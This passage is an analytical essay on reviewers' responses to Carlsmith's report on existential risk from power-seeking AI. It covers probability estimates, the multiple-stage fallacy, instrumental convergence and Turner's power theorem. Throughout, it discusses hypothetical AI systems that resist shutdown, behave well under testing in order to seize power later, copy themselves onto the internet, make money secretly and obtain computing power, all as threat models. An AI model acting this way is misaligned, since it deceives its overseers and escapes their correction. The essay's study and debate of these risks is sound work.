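Anonymous 2's row is much less reliable. Taken literally, it means the reviewer was almost certain that a permanent and unintended loss of human power would not be an existential catastrophe. Very few people believe this, and the reviewer may have been estimating something else, such as the chance of the whole scenario. If the intended answer was about 95%, the other answers would allow a total of up to about 0.5%, matching Aschenbrenner's, though "far below 1%" on disempowerment suggests something smaller. The reviewer's true estimate could therefore be anywhere from practically zero to half a percent, so the <0.001% in the spreadsheet deserves little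 weight.

Thorstad's answers do multiply to exactly the total he stated. But the factor of nearly four million between his estimate and Soares's depends on how precisely he meant two very small numbers. If he had written 1% for alignment difficulty and 5% for disempowerment, his total would have been a hundred times higher, at 0.002%, and he would still have thought the danger negligible. One commenter on Carlsmith's announcement found the 0.00002% laughable. Another replied that extreme probabilities are not wrong in principle, since there are millions of distinct possibilities and most of them must be very unlikely.

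A participant in the same discussion suggested that people should be more hesitant about very low numbers in a chain of premises than about very high ones. This makes sense arithmetically, since moving one premise from 98% to 99.9% raises the product by about 2%, whereas moving one from 2% to 0.1% divides it by twenty. Thorstad may have good reasons for his two low answers, but those answers needed much stronger reasons than an answer of 98% would.

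Comparisons between single premises are also weaker than comparisons between totals, because reviewers may have been answering different questions. Carlsmith warned that people who disagree about a premise "may not have the same thing in mind", and thought the overall probability of permanent disempowerment was less ambiguous. A workshop described in *A model based approach to AI existential risk* had this problem with the premise on high-impact failures. Participants had to combine worlds where well-behaved AI systems were already helping with defence, worlds where warning shots had provoked a strong response, and worlds where a dangerous system appeared too suddenly for anyone to react. A reviewer who pictured mainly the second kind could easily say 10%, and one who pictured the third could say 95%. This may explain some of the disagreement between Wallace and Anonymous 1.

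If the reviewers anchored on Carlsmith's numbers, their estimates would look closer together than their views really were. The size of this effect is hard to judge, but outright copying was uncommon. Excluding Soares, the reviewers gave 64 estimates for individual premises, and nine match Carlsmith's exactly, three of them Aschenbrenner's. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who was not one of the twelve reviewers, estimated the premises in the Alignment Newsletter without checking Carlsmith's figures and got 3%, then about 4%. But Carlsmith thanks Shah in his acknowledgements for input on earlier stages of the project, so Shah was already familiar with the argument.

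Without the four questionable rows (Kokotajlo, Soares, Wallace and Anonymous 2), the median of the remaining eight estimates is still 2.75%, and the mean falls to about 7%. The highest estimate is still more than a million times the lowest, which is Thorstad's. Without Thorstad, the other seven range from Garfinkel's 0.4% to Lifland's 30%, a factor of about 75. Garfinkel and Lifland both answered all six questions and gave totals that match the product of their answers. They disagreed most about alignment difficulty, where Garfinkel gave 15% and Lifland 75%.

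## Reviewers who put the risk higher

Nanda (9%) and Levinstein (12%) put the risk somewhat above Carlsmith's 5%, while Lifland (30%), Kokotajlo (65%) and Soares (above 77%) put it much higher. These last three were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about AI and the people building it. They also thought that splitting the argument into six steps had lowered his estimate, an objection that doesn't depend on their pessimism.

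### Soares: little time and a poor response

Soares thought a very capable AI would mostly need a lot of high-quality thinking to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of a lead to defeat everyone else. He argued that molecular machines are possible, since living cells already contain them, and that an AI with an internet connection could earn money anonymously and hire people to do the physical work. He also expected abilities to arrive in jumps. As an analogy, he said he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of trained software engineers' time that he couldn't do with a million hours of six-year-olds' time.

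Carlsmith found the example of the six-year-olds fairly convincing but doubted the general claim, because even a technology that seems all-or-nothing can start with poor versions. The first aeroplanes flew only a few hundred feet, and it took years of improvement before one could cross the Atlantic. He also found a sudden takeover much harder to imagine if the AI had no molecular machines, engineered diseases or unlimited hacking, and had to rely on persuasion, economic output and conventional weapons. Much of their later disagreement depends on whether dangerous abilities would arrive gradually, which would give people time to notice trouble and correct it.

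On timelines, Soares gave a probability of 85%, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. He recalled that around 2006 people thought human-level AI was far off because computers couldn't recognise images, play Go or write simple programs. By 2021 computers could do nearly all of this, and sceptics had trouble naming the next hurdle. He wouldn't have been shocked to learn that some group was on the brink of human-level AI, though he allowed that it might take another 20 years. Carlsmith replied that people can only name the hurdles for a technology if they understand what it requires, and he didn't think anyone understood AI that well. He also pointed to neuroscience, where after more than 50 years of impressive progress researchers may be less than halfway to emulating a human brain.

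Alignment difficulty explains more of the gap between Carlsmith and Soares than timelines do. Carlsmith's premise requires dangerous systems to look good enough to deploy, and Soares thought this condition would be very easily met because he expected people to behave badly under pressure. In one of his scenarios, developers find a system planning to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans stop showing up in their tests, and carry on. In another, a team releases an unsafe system because a foreign government has a copy of the code and is using it even more recklessly. He expected the future to be more like the war novel *Catch-22*, in which everyone fumbles, than the heroic film *Saving Private Ryan*.

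Carlsmith could imagine the scenario with the foreign government, but he thought that if the head of a leading AI company read a plan for killing everyone, the reaction would go well beyond another round of training. He added that some kinds of incompetence help, because people tend to distrust strange new technologies and overreact to small accidents, as they have with nuclear power.

Soares thought things could end badly even if alignment was not extraordinarily hard, as long as it took longer than the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and someone deploying one. He compared hoping that it would be easy to a programmer hoping that his code has no bugs. He noted that natural selection trained humans very hard to reproduce, and they still invented condoms. Carlsmith replied that developers, unlike evolution, will be looking for such failures and trying to prevent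 them. He expected them to spend years working with systems advanced enough to teach them about the real problem. He also thought it misleading to picture a single "big red deploy button" that people press with no idea what will happen, since each release would build on evidence from earlier, more limited ones.

The two also disagreed about warning shots. A failure only teaches people something if it is bad enough to alarm them but mild enough to survive. Soares thought very few AI failures would be both, because abilities might improve slowly for years and then pass the dangerous threshold "in a weekend". He also didn't expect people to make good use of a warning. The coronavirus was a $10 trillion warning about pandemics, and he predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous and, he thought, has dubious benefits. That research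 is defended by a handful of academics, and AI would have far richer defenders.

Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he thought the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were instructive too. He imagined an AI system that crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before people stopped it by turning off the internet. He could see this leading to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb each other's computing centres. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought a system was very unlikely to be capable of that much harm and no more. If he is right, governments will have hardly any warnings to respond to, so the disagreement about how they would respond matters less than the one about how likely such warnings are.

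Carlsmith partly conceded the point. He had been thinking of raising his 40% estimate for disempowerment, since a system that can do a trillion dollars of damage might often be able to do much more. Raising it to 60% would take his overall estimate from 5% to nearly 8%.

In a draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter, which appears under Soares's comments, Rohin Shah found it hard to turn Soares's arguments on timelines and alignment into concrete disagreements with the report. I think this is a real weakness of the review. Soares wrote several times that he was not sure where he and Carlsmith differed. He gave vivid reasons for pessimism, but his probabilities above 90% seem to rest on a general view of how competent people are, which a few examples such as the pandemic can't establish.

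### Kokotajlo: fast progress and a little deference

Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI, explained his 50% chance of APS systems by 2030 in the comments under Carlsmith's list of reviews. He argued that someone who is 80% confident that a trillion times more computing power than developers used around 2020 would be enough to build such a system should be at least 40% confident that a million times more would be enough. Otherwise, they would have to claim they can tell two very similar and outlandish hypothetical situations apart. A million is six factors of ten, and he expected developers to increase computing power by five or six factors of ten in a decade, compared with one or two at the older pace.

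One objection to Kokotajlo's reasoning is that it would have produced false alarms in earlier decades. He replied that before about 2010 nobody knew how reliably AI systems improve with size, and spending on computing power was not growing quickly. Both he and Carlsmith expected the improvement with size to continue for a while. Carlsmith was less sure that a system with excellent scores on language tests could also plan and act strategically in the world. He gave only a 65% chance that the trillion-fold increase would be enough, so he put much less weight on the next few years.

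According to the public spreadsheet, Kokotajlo also thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and that there are many ways we might not get useful ones. Carlsmith described one in the report, where a misaligned system with long-term objectives might behave well for years after deployment because seeking power openly would not yet be worth the risk of getting caught.

His review also included an argument that the spreadsheet lists as "minimal deference to pessimists". Carlsmith had sketched a similar argument in his replies to Soares. He started with the chance that human-level AI arrives by 2070, then considered how likely the researchers at MIRI are to be right about what happens next. Even a little deference to them can raise the estimate substantially. Suppose a reader accepts Carlsmith's 65% on timelines and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that MIRI's pessimists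 are right, in which case catastrophe is 90% likely. The overall chance of catastrophe is then nearly 12%, even if the reader sees no danger in the other four-fifths of cases.

This argument only works if the pessimists deserve a one-in-five chance of being right. Someone who thinks that the selection bias Carlsmith suspected in himself also explains much of MIRI's confidence might give them one in fifty, and would get only about 1% from the argument.

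### Lifland: what it takes to be safe

Lifland thought the report asked the wrong question. He wanted people to approach AI as players approach a strategy board game, by looking for positions from which they will probably win. In a winning position, aligned systems would be widespread and there would be almost no chance of anyone deploying a misaligned one. An intermediate position might be one where the leading developers have agreed to slow down, less dangerous AI systems help police the rest, and researchers have time to work on alignment.

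Lifland thought people reason differently about the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it, even though the two add up to 100%. When people ask how a catastrophe might happen, they tend to imagine a particular AI system, or set of systems, and judge whether it would take over, whereas asking what safety requires makes them consider everyone who might build one.

Suppose 20 organisations can each build a dangerous system, and each has a 5% chance of losing control of it disastrously. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one loses control this way is 64%. A very high probability for one of the later premises may therefore be right even though it feels overconfident.

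Carlsmith had covered part of this in the report, warning that small risks add up across many actors and that the least cautious developers might move fastest. But he noted that the risks need not be independent, since if alignment turns out easy, it will probably be easy for most developers. Pharmaceutical companies also compete fiercely, and regulation and legal liability have stopped them from abandoning safety.

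In his reply to Lifland, Carlsmith said the chance of reaching a very good future was too broad a question, because it also depends on whether people misuse aligned AI and on disasters unrelated to AI. He agreed that he could have put more emphasis on the need to reach a state where nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland answered that even if you only care about avoiding obvious catastrophes, you need to know which states would be stable enough. I think Lifland is right that this narrower question is worth asking, but neither gave a separate estimate for it in that exchange. Lifland's 30% estimate comes from the same six premises as everyone else's, and he put the total risk of existential catastrophe from AI at about 35–40%.

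### Levinstein and Nanda

The public spreadsheet lists the main objections of the other two reviewers. Nanda thought that Carlsmith's discussion of deployment focused too much on people weighing costs and benefits, and not enough on their biases. Carlsmith called this part of the report a toy model, and he mentioned overconfidence and the thrill of discovery. Nanda's point still matters, because a team that has worked on a system for years may miss the danger even if its incentives favour caution. His total was higher than Carlsmith's because of his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment.

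Nanda also wanted warning shots to be a separate premise. This would make the argument clearer but add a seventh step to a calculation that Soares already thought had too many.

Levinstein wanted the report to pay more attention to the balance of power between aligned and misaligned systems, the possibility that people would hand power to AI voluntarily, humans' advantages besides intelligence, and the fact that humans aren't especially power-seeking. Some of these look like reasons for optimism. Aligned systems could help defend people from misaligned ones, for example, and if the most intelligent animals we know of don't generally crave power, that is some evidence against instrumental convergence. Yet his overall estimate of the risk was more than twice Carlsmith's, mainly because he thought alignment was more likely to be difficult.

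### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, wrote about the multiple-stage fallacy before Carlsmith's report and later used the idea against Open Philanthropy. Soares's example is a forecast by Nate Silver, who is known for predicting elections. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

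An example shows how much it matters to take the earlier steps into account. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate has a rare gift for campaigning. He has a 95% chance of passing each of six stages if he has the gift, and a 40% chance if he doesn't. His chance of passing the first stage is therefore 51%. Each stage he passes makes it more likely that he has the gift, so his chance of passing the next one rises. The table compares a forecaster who keeps saying 51% with one who learns from each stage.

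| Stage | Chance, if the forecaster doesn't learn | Product so far | Chance, if the forecaster learns | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2 | 51% | 26% | 60% | 31% |
| 3 | 51% | 13% | 72% | 22% |
| 4 | 51% | 7% | 82% | 18% |
| 5 | 51% | 3% | 89% | 16% |
| 6 | 51% | 1.8% | 92% | 15% |

The correct answer is 15%, more than eight times the first forecaster's 1.8%. Avoiding very high probabilities has a similar effect. Someone who never assigns a step more than 80% can't reach a combined probability above 26% for six steps, however good the evidence is.

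Soares thought both mistakes might have affected Carlsmith's number. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain by staying near 50% on each premise will get about 1.5% from six premises and 12.5% from three. Carlsmith's 5% is between the two. If he had been giving middling answers to everything, his three-premise version should have given a higher total than his six-premise one. The two totals agree, but this is weak evidence in his favour because he deliberately made them match.

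Soares thought that Carlsmith's other check, restating the argument in terms of things going well, did not answer his objection. Carlsmith's positive version listed ways to avoid catastrophe, any one of which would be enough. Six such chances of 50% each would give a 98% chance of survival, so this version is biased in the same direction as the original. Soares wanted to see a list of things that must all go right. His example list was at least 20 years for humanity to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture that takes the problem seriously. Someone might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, for a 22.5% chance of survival. He stressed that these were not his own numbers.

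Carlsmith found the example helpful but questioned whether humanity needs all three conditions to survive. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance otherwise, the total chance of survival is 61% instead of 22.5%. Soares's version therefore shows how much the form of an argument can affect the answer, but not which form is right.

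Carlsmith thought that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, he thought it right to multiply the probabilities. But if a common cause links the steps, such as Trump being a very effective campaigner, he thought a good argument should make that cause a premise. For AI, he suggested that fast progress or general incompetence might be such a cause, but he doubted that the ease of alignment has much to do with when AI arrives or how well people respond.

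When Carlsmith first announced the draft, one commenter argued that multiplying the probabilities of each step underestimates the chance of success mainly when someone is competently trying to succeed, because their skill affects every step. Silver's forecast fits this well. In Carlsmith's argument, the clearest example of such an actor is a misaligned system trying to gain power, and its skill would affect the later premises more than the early ones. I think this is the best reason to raise his probabilities for high-impact failures and disempowerment.

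Carlsmith's first three answers multiply to about 21%, so this correction cannot raise his total above that, even if catastrophe were certain after that point. Reaching Lifland's 30%, let alone Soares's 77%, requires disagreeing with him about timelines, incentives or alignment difficulty.

Carlsmith's 5% also leaves out catastrophes in which one of the premises is false. In reply to Soares, he said the most likely of these were cases where incentives were weaker than he assumed, or where alignment was easy but people got it wrong anyway. He didn't think they made up close to half of the total risk. If they made up half, his estimate would be 10%, but he added a percentage point or two for them, which makes them about 17% to 29% of the total.

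### Whether 95% confidence in safety is too high

Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague, made a more basic objection as soon as Carlsmith announced the draft in April 2021. A 5% chance of catastrophe means 95% confidence that it won't happen, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He thought people treat a low number as cautious when it is as strong a claim as a high one. He already expected a catastrophe by default, so he asked what the world would have to look like for Carlsmith to find one likely.

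Carlsmith took the worry seriously and said that he could be wrong in either direction. He would raise his estimate if his specific reasons for doubt failed, or if a large body of experts, with models as good as those of climate science, agreed on a higher number. But he didn't think a method has to give a high probability to every event that turns out to happen. For example, if Bob has been wrong in 99 of his last 100 predictions, you should doubt the next one, even if it happens to be right.

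Other commenters also defended low numbers. One pointed out that a specific event shouldn't be assumed equally likely to happen or not happen, because most events that specific never happen. Another tried to answer Bensinger's question directly, saying that if disaster were likely, they would have expected humans to be much worse at coordinating, with a nuclear war some time after 1945 and many more plane crashes.

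By Carlsmith's own estimates, 48 percentage points of his 95% come from worlds where APS systems are not feasible by 2070 or where there is no strong incentive to build them. Another 31 come from worlds where alignment isn't that hard, and about 15 from worlds where no failure does enormous damage or where people recover from the ones that do. So about half of his confidence doesn't depend on how safe these systems would be. If people can build them and have strong reasons to, his estimates imply about a 90% chance of avoiding a catastrophe of this kind. Bensinger's question has more force against the 90% than against the 95%, because the 90% depends mostly on alignment difficulty, the premise Carlsmith was least sure about.

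Bensinger also suspected that people in this community quote low numbers to avoid sounding alarmist. He complained that 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, had put the risk from AI at 1–10% in 2017, although he believed at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would have said more than 10%. Shah offered to bet against this belief. Carlsmith said it conflicted with his own evidence, and cited two earlier surveys of experts in which the median answer was 5%.

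Another commenter thought both sides were biased, since people protecting their reputations have a reason to give low estimates, while safety researchers have often chosen their work because they are unusually worried. Carlsmith agreed that there is a danger in giving low estimates to avoid seeming strange, but he saw a similar danger in giving high ones out of caution, and said he had tried to do neither.

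## Reviewers who put the risk lower

Seven reviewers put the risk below Carlsmith's 5%, from Tarsney's 3.5% down to Thorstad's 0.00002%. Some found central ideas in the report unclear, such as what it means for an AI system to plan. Some rejected one of the early premises, especially the one about how hard alignment is. Others expected people to correct failures before the damage became permanent, or doubted that losing power to AI would be so bad.

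Rejecting an early premise lowered the estimates most. Thorstad's estimate fell by a factor of 400 because of the premise about alignment difficulty, and Wallace's fell by a factor of 6.5 because of the one about timelines. Confidence that people would prevent or correct failures lowered more reviewers' estimates, but usually only by a factor of 1.3 to 3, with Thorstad's the exception at about 170. Doubts about the outcome usually mattered least, and the reviewers gave no separate figures for their complaints about unclear ideas.

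### Planning, objectives and the couch potato

Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject and agreed with a large part of it. His main worry about its language was that describing a system as planning in pursuit of "objectives" leads readers to imagine something single-minded and ambitious.

Garfinkel's counterexample was a couch potato who stays at home playing video games. This person plans, since he considers going to the gym and decides against it, and he understands the world well enough to count as strategically aware, but he has no interest in seizing power. Building such a system sounds like strapping thousands of rockets to an object so that their thrust cancels out, if it means choosing objectives that balance out to laziness when the system pursues each of them to the extreme. Garfinkel didn't think human laziness depends on such a delicate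 balance, and he preferred to talk about a system's behaviour and the processes that shape it.

Carlsmith replied that couch potatoes do have objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding the gym, and that they will seek power when it takes little enough effort. Most, for example, would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He also thought the example left out the hard part, building something as harmless as a couch potato that outperforms people at science, hacking and military strategy. But he granted that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes in other respects, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without making it much more inclined to seek power.

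The two also meant different things by planning. Garfinkel meant using simulated instead of real experience to improve a system's policy, its rule for turning inputs into actions. A system could in principle learn the same behaviour through enough real trial and error, so he didn't think planning makes a system act more like an agent. He thought it raises the risk because it can hide what a system is learning. If a Bond villain could learn to conquer the world only by trying repeatedly, the way people learn to ride a bike, someone would stop him after the first few attempts.

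Carlsmith cared about whether a system chooses its actions by predicting their effects, however it acquired that ability. By his definition, a system that has finished learning can still plan a takeover, and a system can learn to plan through ordinary trial and error. If Garfinkel is right, much of the danger comes from planning that developers can't observe, and they could reduce it by making the simulations readable. Under Carlsmith's definition, the danger can arise in more ways.

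Garfinkel also expected large tasks to involve many separate AI systems, much as thousands of people and programs contributed to the International Space Station. He was more optimistic about a world where power-seeking emerged only from the interaction of many parts, because keeping people involved would help more in that case. Carlsmith agreed, but warned that much of the useful thinking might still happen inside parts that nobody understands.

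Other reviewers had similar complaints. According to the public spreadsheet, Thorstad wanted to know more about agentic planning and about how much strategic awareness the argument requires, and Anonymous 2 was hesitant about the definition of APS systems. Aschenbrenner thought the difference between planning and strategic awareness was fuzzy.

### Whether bad goals lead to power-seeking

Carlsmith expects that if a flaw in an APS system's objectives makes it misbehave in some situations, it will also seek power improperly in some situations, because power is useful for so many objectives. Garfinkel called this version of instrumental convergence the least convincing part of the report.

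He accepted a more abstract claim, that harmful power-seeking would be the best way to achieve the vast majority of possible goals. But developers don't pick goals at random. Suppose they train a system with a lot of human feedback, punishing it for anything close to violence and for walking through the one door marked "FIRE EXIT" in its training environment. In a new building, it still avoids violence but sometimes uses other fire exits. The system is misaligned, but this mistake wouldn't make it seek power.

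Carlsmith found this example useful. He suspected that power-seeking follows more naturally from goals about outcomes than from rules of conduct such as "don't use fire exits", and he said his report needed to be clearer about this.

Garfinkel then simplified the problem to a toy car that cannot plan. The car can leave its engine off, or turn it on and choose among many speeds. Nearly every goal defined over the car's movements would require turning the engine on, so this action is extremely instrumentally convergent. Yet a trainer who always gives negative feedback for turning the engine on will soon have a car that leaves it off. Adding thousands of finer speed settings would greatly increase the number of goals that favour turning the engine on, but would not make the training harder.

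Garfinkel considered two ways in which training might fail in more complicated cases. A system might learn the wrong lesson, as when it avoids doors marked "EXIT" in green paint but walks through one marked in red. He thought this kind of failure would have to be extremely large for a system consistently punished for violence to try to conquer the world. People might also reward bad behaviour by mistake, as they did with a system that only appeared to grasp an object. But he thought that people would have to keep rewarding many clumsy, alarming attempts at conquest before a helpful assistant became a successful conqueror.

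Carlsmith worried mainly that people would reward good behaviour produced by bad reasoning, rather than visibly bad behaviour. For example, a system might behave well now so that it could gain power later, and he thought rewarding it would strengthen that reasoning along with the behaviour. Garfinkel's argument is much weaker against this, because there would be no clumsy misbehaviour for people to notice. He accepted part of the point, saying that dangerous changes could more plausibly escape attention if a system planned with simulations that people couldn't interpret.

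Garfinkel also disagreed with Carlsmith about evolution. Carlsmith, like Soares, took people's lack of interest in passing on their genes as a warning about training AI, but Garfinkel found it reassuring. If evolution had inevitably made humans care only about passing on their genes, he would have worried that developers had very little freedom to shape an AI system's goals. Carlsmith said he didn't really understand this argument.

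Garfinkel had a better argument about what evolution rewarded. Violence often helped our ancestors, and he recalled high-end estimates that people who left descendants may have committed about 0.25 murders each on average. AI developers would almost never reward murder, and they might regularly reward a system for letting people switch it off. Human power-seeking is therefore poor evidence that AI systems will seek power. Even with their violent history, most people would refuse to disembowel an acquaintance with their hands and teeth to achieve something they cherish. Garfinkel found it easy to imagine a system just as averse to killing its user, whatever it might gain.

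Carlsmith basically agreed that this might work and called it one of his main sources of optimism. But he worried that a system trained not to kill people might find a substitute, such as freezing them cryonically, and that the aversion might not survive as the system became more capable. Developers also want systems to gain power in some ways, such as by learning useful information, so they can't simply train them to avoid anything that resembles power-seeking.

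### Thorstad's longer argument

In his review, Thorstad wanted more positive argument for instrumental convergence. He returned to the subject in 2023 in "Exaggerating the risks", a series on his blog, Reflective Altruism. The eighth part wrapped up his discussion of Carlsmith. He separated the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will try to get it. He considered the first nearly trivial, since more power would help even toddlers and toads achieve their goals, but he argued that it doesn't imply that an agent is disposed to disempower humanity.

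Thorstad strengthened the distinction in his 2024 paper on power-seeking theorems. Even if many agents seek some power, the argument for catastrophe also needs a claim he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that they will seek so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. He uses himself as an example. Money would help him with many of his goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Very few people want to rule the world, and he thinks most would find the prospect unappealing.

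The usual informal argument for the stronger claim is that people will deploy misaligned systems, which will then seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that placed slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighed the system's concern about disempowerment.

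Known failures are much milder than that. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. In another, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys and kept collecting them while ignoring the chests. Thorstad argues that these were very simple systems and that modern language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

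The refusal is weak evidence about what a more powerful system would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system planning to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans. The refusal shows that a language model can work out the right answer when asked, but Carlsmith worries about whether a system would act on it. In his 2024 paper, Thorstad treated understanding and motivation as separate questions, and said that anyone who expects superintelligent systems to lack moral motivation has to argue for that view.

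### Turner's theorem and Dreamland

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad's main target is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in the current state, and V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from then on, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ between 0 and 1. E is an average over the different rewards the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) leaves only future reward, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. A state gives an agent more power if the agent can do better from there, on average, across the goals it might have.

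Turner and colleagues proved that more options usually mean more power. Suppose the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of all the futures available from another. Then, among all the ways of assigning any given set of rewards to the states, at least as many give more power to the first state as give more power to the second. Under some further conditions, a similar result holds for which action is best.

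For example, suppose a patient agent can shut down permanently or enter a room with four places where it can stay as long as it likes. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to these five destinations. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 24 of them, and the agent prefers the room in the other 96, or 80%. Turner and colleagues concluded that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also conjectured that the agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone else.

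Thorstad objects by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of connected states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely inside Dreamland but can never leave, and everything it does there is harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 96 states, there are now 100 destinations, and the highest reward is in Dreamland for 96% of the possible orders. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to enter Dreamland.

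Someone who accepts that conclusion also has to accept that the danger is easy to fix, since developers could give every system a Dreamland. The more natural response is that an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much the same and value them about equally. But then we can't predict what the agent will prefer by counting states, and the argument about shutdown also depended on doing that. The theorem's defenders could count only the differences that agents would care about, but they would first need to know something about the agents' goals.

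Thorstad also questions what we can learn about any actual agent from the reshuffled rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements of values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Garfinkel made the same point in 2021 with a toy car, noting that extra speed settings wouldn't make it harder to train. Both arguments depend on training shaping an agent's values fairly well, which Carlsmith doubts.

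A benevolent agent can also seek power in Turner's sense. An agent that wants to save the whales will try to put itself in a better position to do so, and this needn't harm anyone. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who found that with few assumptions about what agents want, only a handful of instrumental goals are convergent. One of them is keeping options open, but Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving fewer others to interact with.

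### What the dispute leaves standing

Carlsmith has since acknowledged that his discussion of instrumental convergence is one of the weakest parts of the report. He still thinks it reasonable to expect a misaligned system to seek power in some situations. But he now says that showing it will do so in the situations it actually meets also requires considering how well people can control its objectives, abilities and circumstances. He describes the report's section on this as more a catalogue of challenges than a direct argument. He thinks a cleaner argument applies only to systems so powerful that they could take over very easily in many different ways.

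Since his review, Tarsney has analysed the claim with formal decision theory in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He concludes that it contains at least an element of truth, but that it might not help much with predictions, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. His conclusion is much milder than Thorstad's. In 2021, Tarsney gave alignment difficulty a probability of 50%, higher than Carlsmith's.

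Thorstad and Carlsmith therefore agree more than one would expect from their estimates. Neither thinks there is a simple proof that misaligned AI systems will seek power on a catastrophic scale. But Thorstad's papers mostly show that other people's arguments fail to establish the danger, which is not strong evidence against it. The moral understanding of language models and the scruples of ordinary people are reasons for optimism, but they would support Garfinkel's 15% on alignment difficulty much better than Thorstad's 0.1%.

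Thorstad's other very low answer was 0.5% for permanent disempowerment. In the 2024 paper, he makes a related argument, which he calls the wise fool problem. He argues that writers on AI risk often assume a system wise enough to defeat humanity despite limited resources and active opposition, yet too foolish to appreciate the reasons against doing it. Carlsmith answers similar claims by arguing that intelligence doesn't guarantee good values, so a system might understand human morality well without caring about it. If Carlsmith is right, the problem is less of a paradox than Thorstad suggests, though it still isn't obvious that such a system would defeat humanity.

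### Learning to control AI by learning to build it

According to the spreadsheet, Wallace suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system at all. If people must understand such a system's motivations to build it, they will learn much of what they need to control it before anyone is in danger. He also doubted that people would teach AI its goals through anything as crude as training data.

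Carlsmith's report assumes that developers can build systems without understanding them, and progress since 2021 has mostly supported that assumption. Developers built the leading language models by training them on enormous amounts of data, and researchers still find them hard to interpret. Wallace might answer that these models aren't yet APS systems, and that the last steps will require more understanding.

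Anonymous 1 also thought that greater capability might require better control over AI decisions. But this reviewer still put alignment difficulty at 80%, so that possibility can't have had much effect. Their view that demand for machine learning might slow down probably did more to lower their overall risk estimate.

Aschenbrenner expected developers to solve basic alignment problems because a system that doesn't do roughly what people ask isn't useful. He also expected AI systems that plan strategically to arrive well after other very capable systems, which would give people more experience and better tools. Those tools might even include superintelligent "oracles", systems that only answer questions, to help with alignment. Carlsmith agreed that honest oracles would help a lot, but he wasn't sure that anyone could build them without the oracles developing long-term goals of their own, or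 that their help would stop every careless developer.

### Correction in a world of rivals

Aschenbrenner agreed with Carlsmith about the chance of trillion-dollar failures, but he thought people would then stop them from getting worse. He saw human society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check through competition. His main example was China, which he described as misaligned and probably power-seeking, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. He also pointed to Amazon, which has enormous power but which society still directs more or less towards human goals. He expected society to keep AI in check too, unless a system's abilities suddenly exploded or many systems kept up a coordinated deception for years.

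Carlsmith said that his report doesn't require any single system to take over. Humans compete fiercely, but this hasn't given chimpanzees any power back. He imagined a world of powerful systems that each try to maximise clicks on a different website. These systems might hold each other in check while humans, unable to compete with any of them, lost control of the future. This is a strong reply to the examples of China and Amazon, because both are made up of humans and depend on them. Competition protects people only if they, or AI systems that serve them, are among the competitors.

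Aschenbrenner thought they would, because the world would already be full of other AI systems. Specialised defensive programs could block hacking, and the American and Chinese militaries would have strong reasons to ensure that their systems fought each other instead of conspiring. Carlsmith doubted that people could rely on a misaligned system to fight for them, especially since they would have to give it more resources to help it win. He also thought many systems could fail at once, because if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one.

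Aschenbrenner's most concrete suggestion was to control computing power. If a rogue system started causing havoc, the US Navy could intercept chip shipments, and missiles could destroy the system's data centres. Carlsmith agreed that large data centres would make the biggest projects easier to track. But training uses far more computing power than running a finished system, so a trained system might be dangerous without a large share of the world's chips. It could also buy computing power, or persuade people to provide it, and governments might hesitate too long before attacking.

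They disagreed about deception in a similar way. Aschenbrenner thought it implausible that a system could seem harmless through years of testing and use, gain control of every rival military and then reveal its true plans. Carlsmith didn't expect that either. He imagined AI systems copying themselves onto the internet and making money secretly, or winning over a company, until the world had to live with such problems alongside its others. He did find some comfort in a slow transition, which he expected to involve complicated bargaining between people and various AI systems instead of a single AI bloc opposed to humanity.

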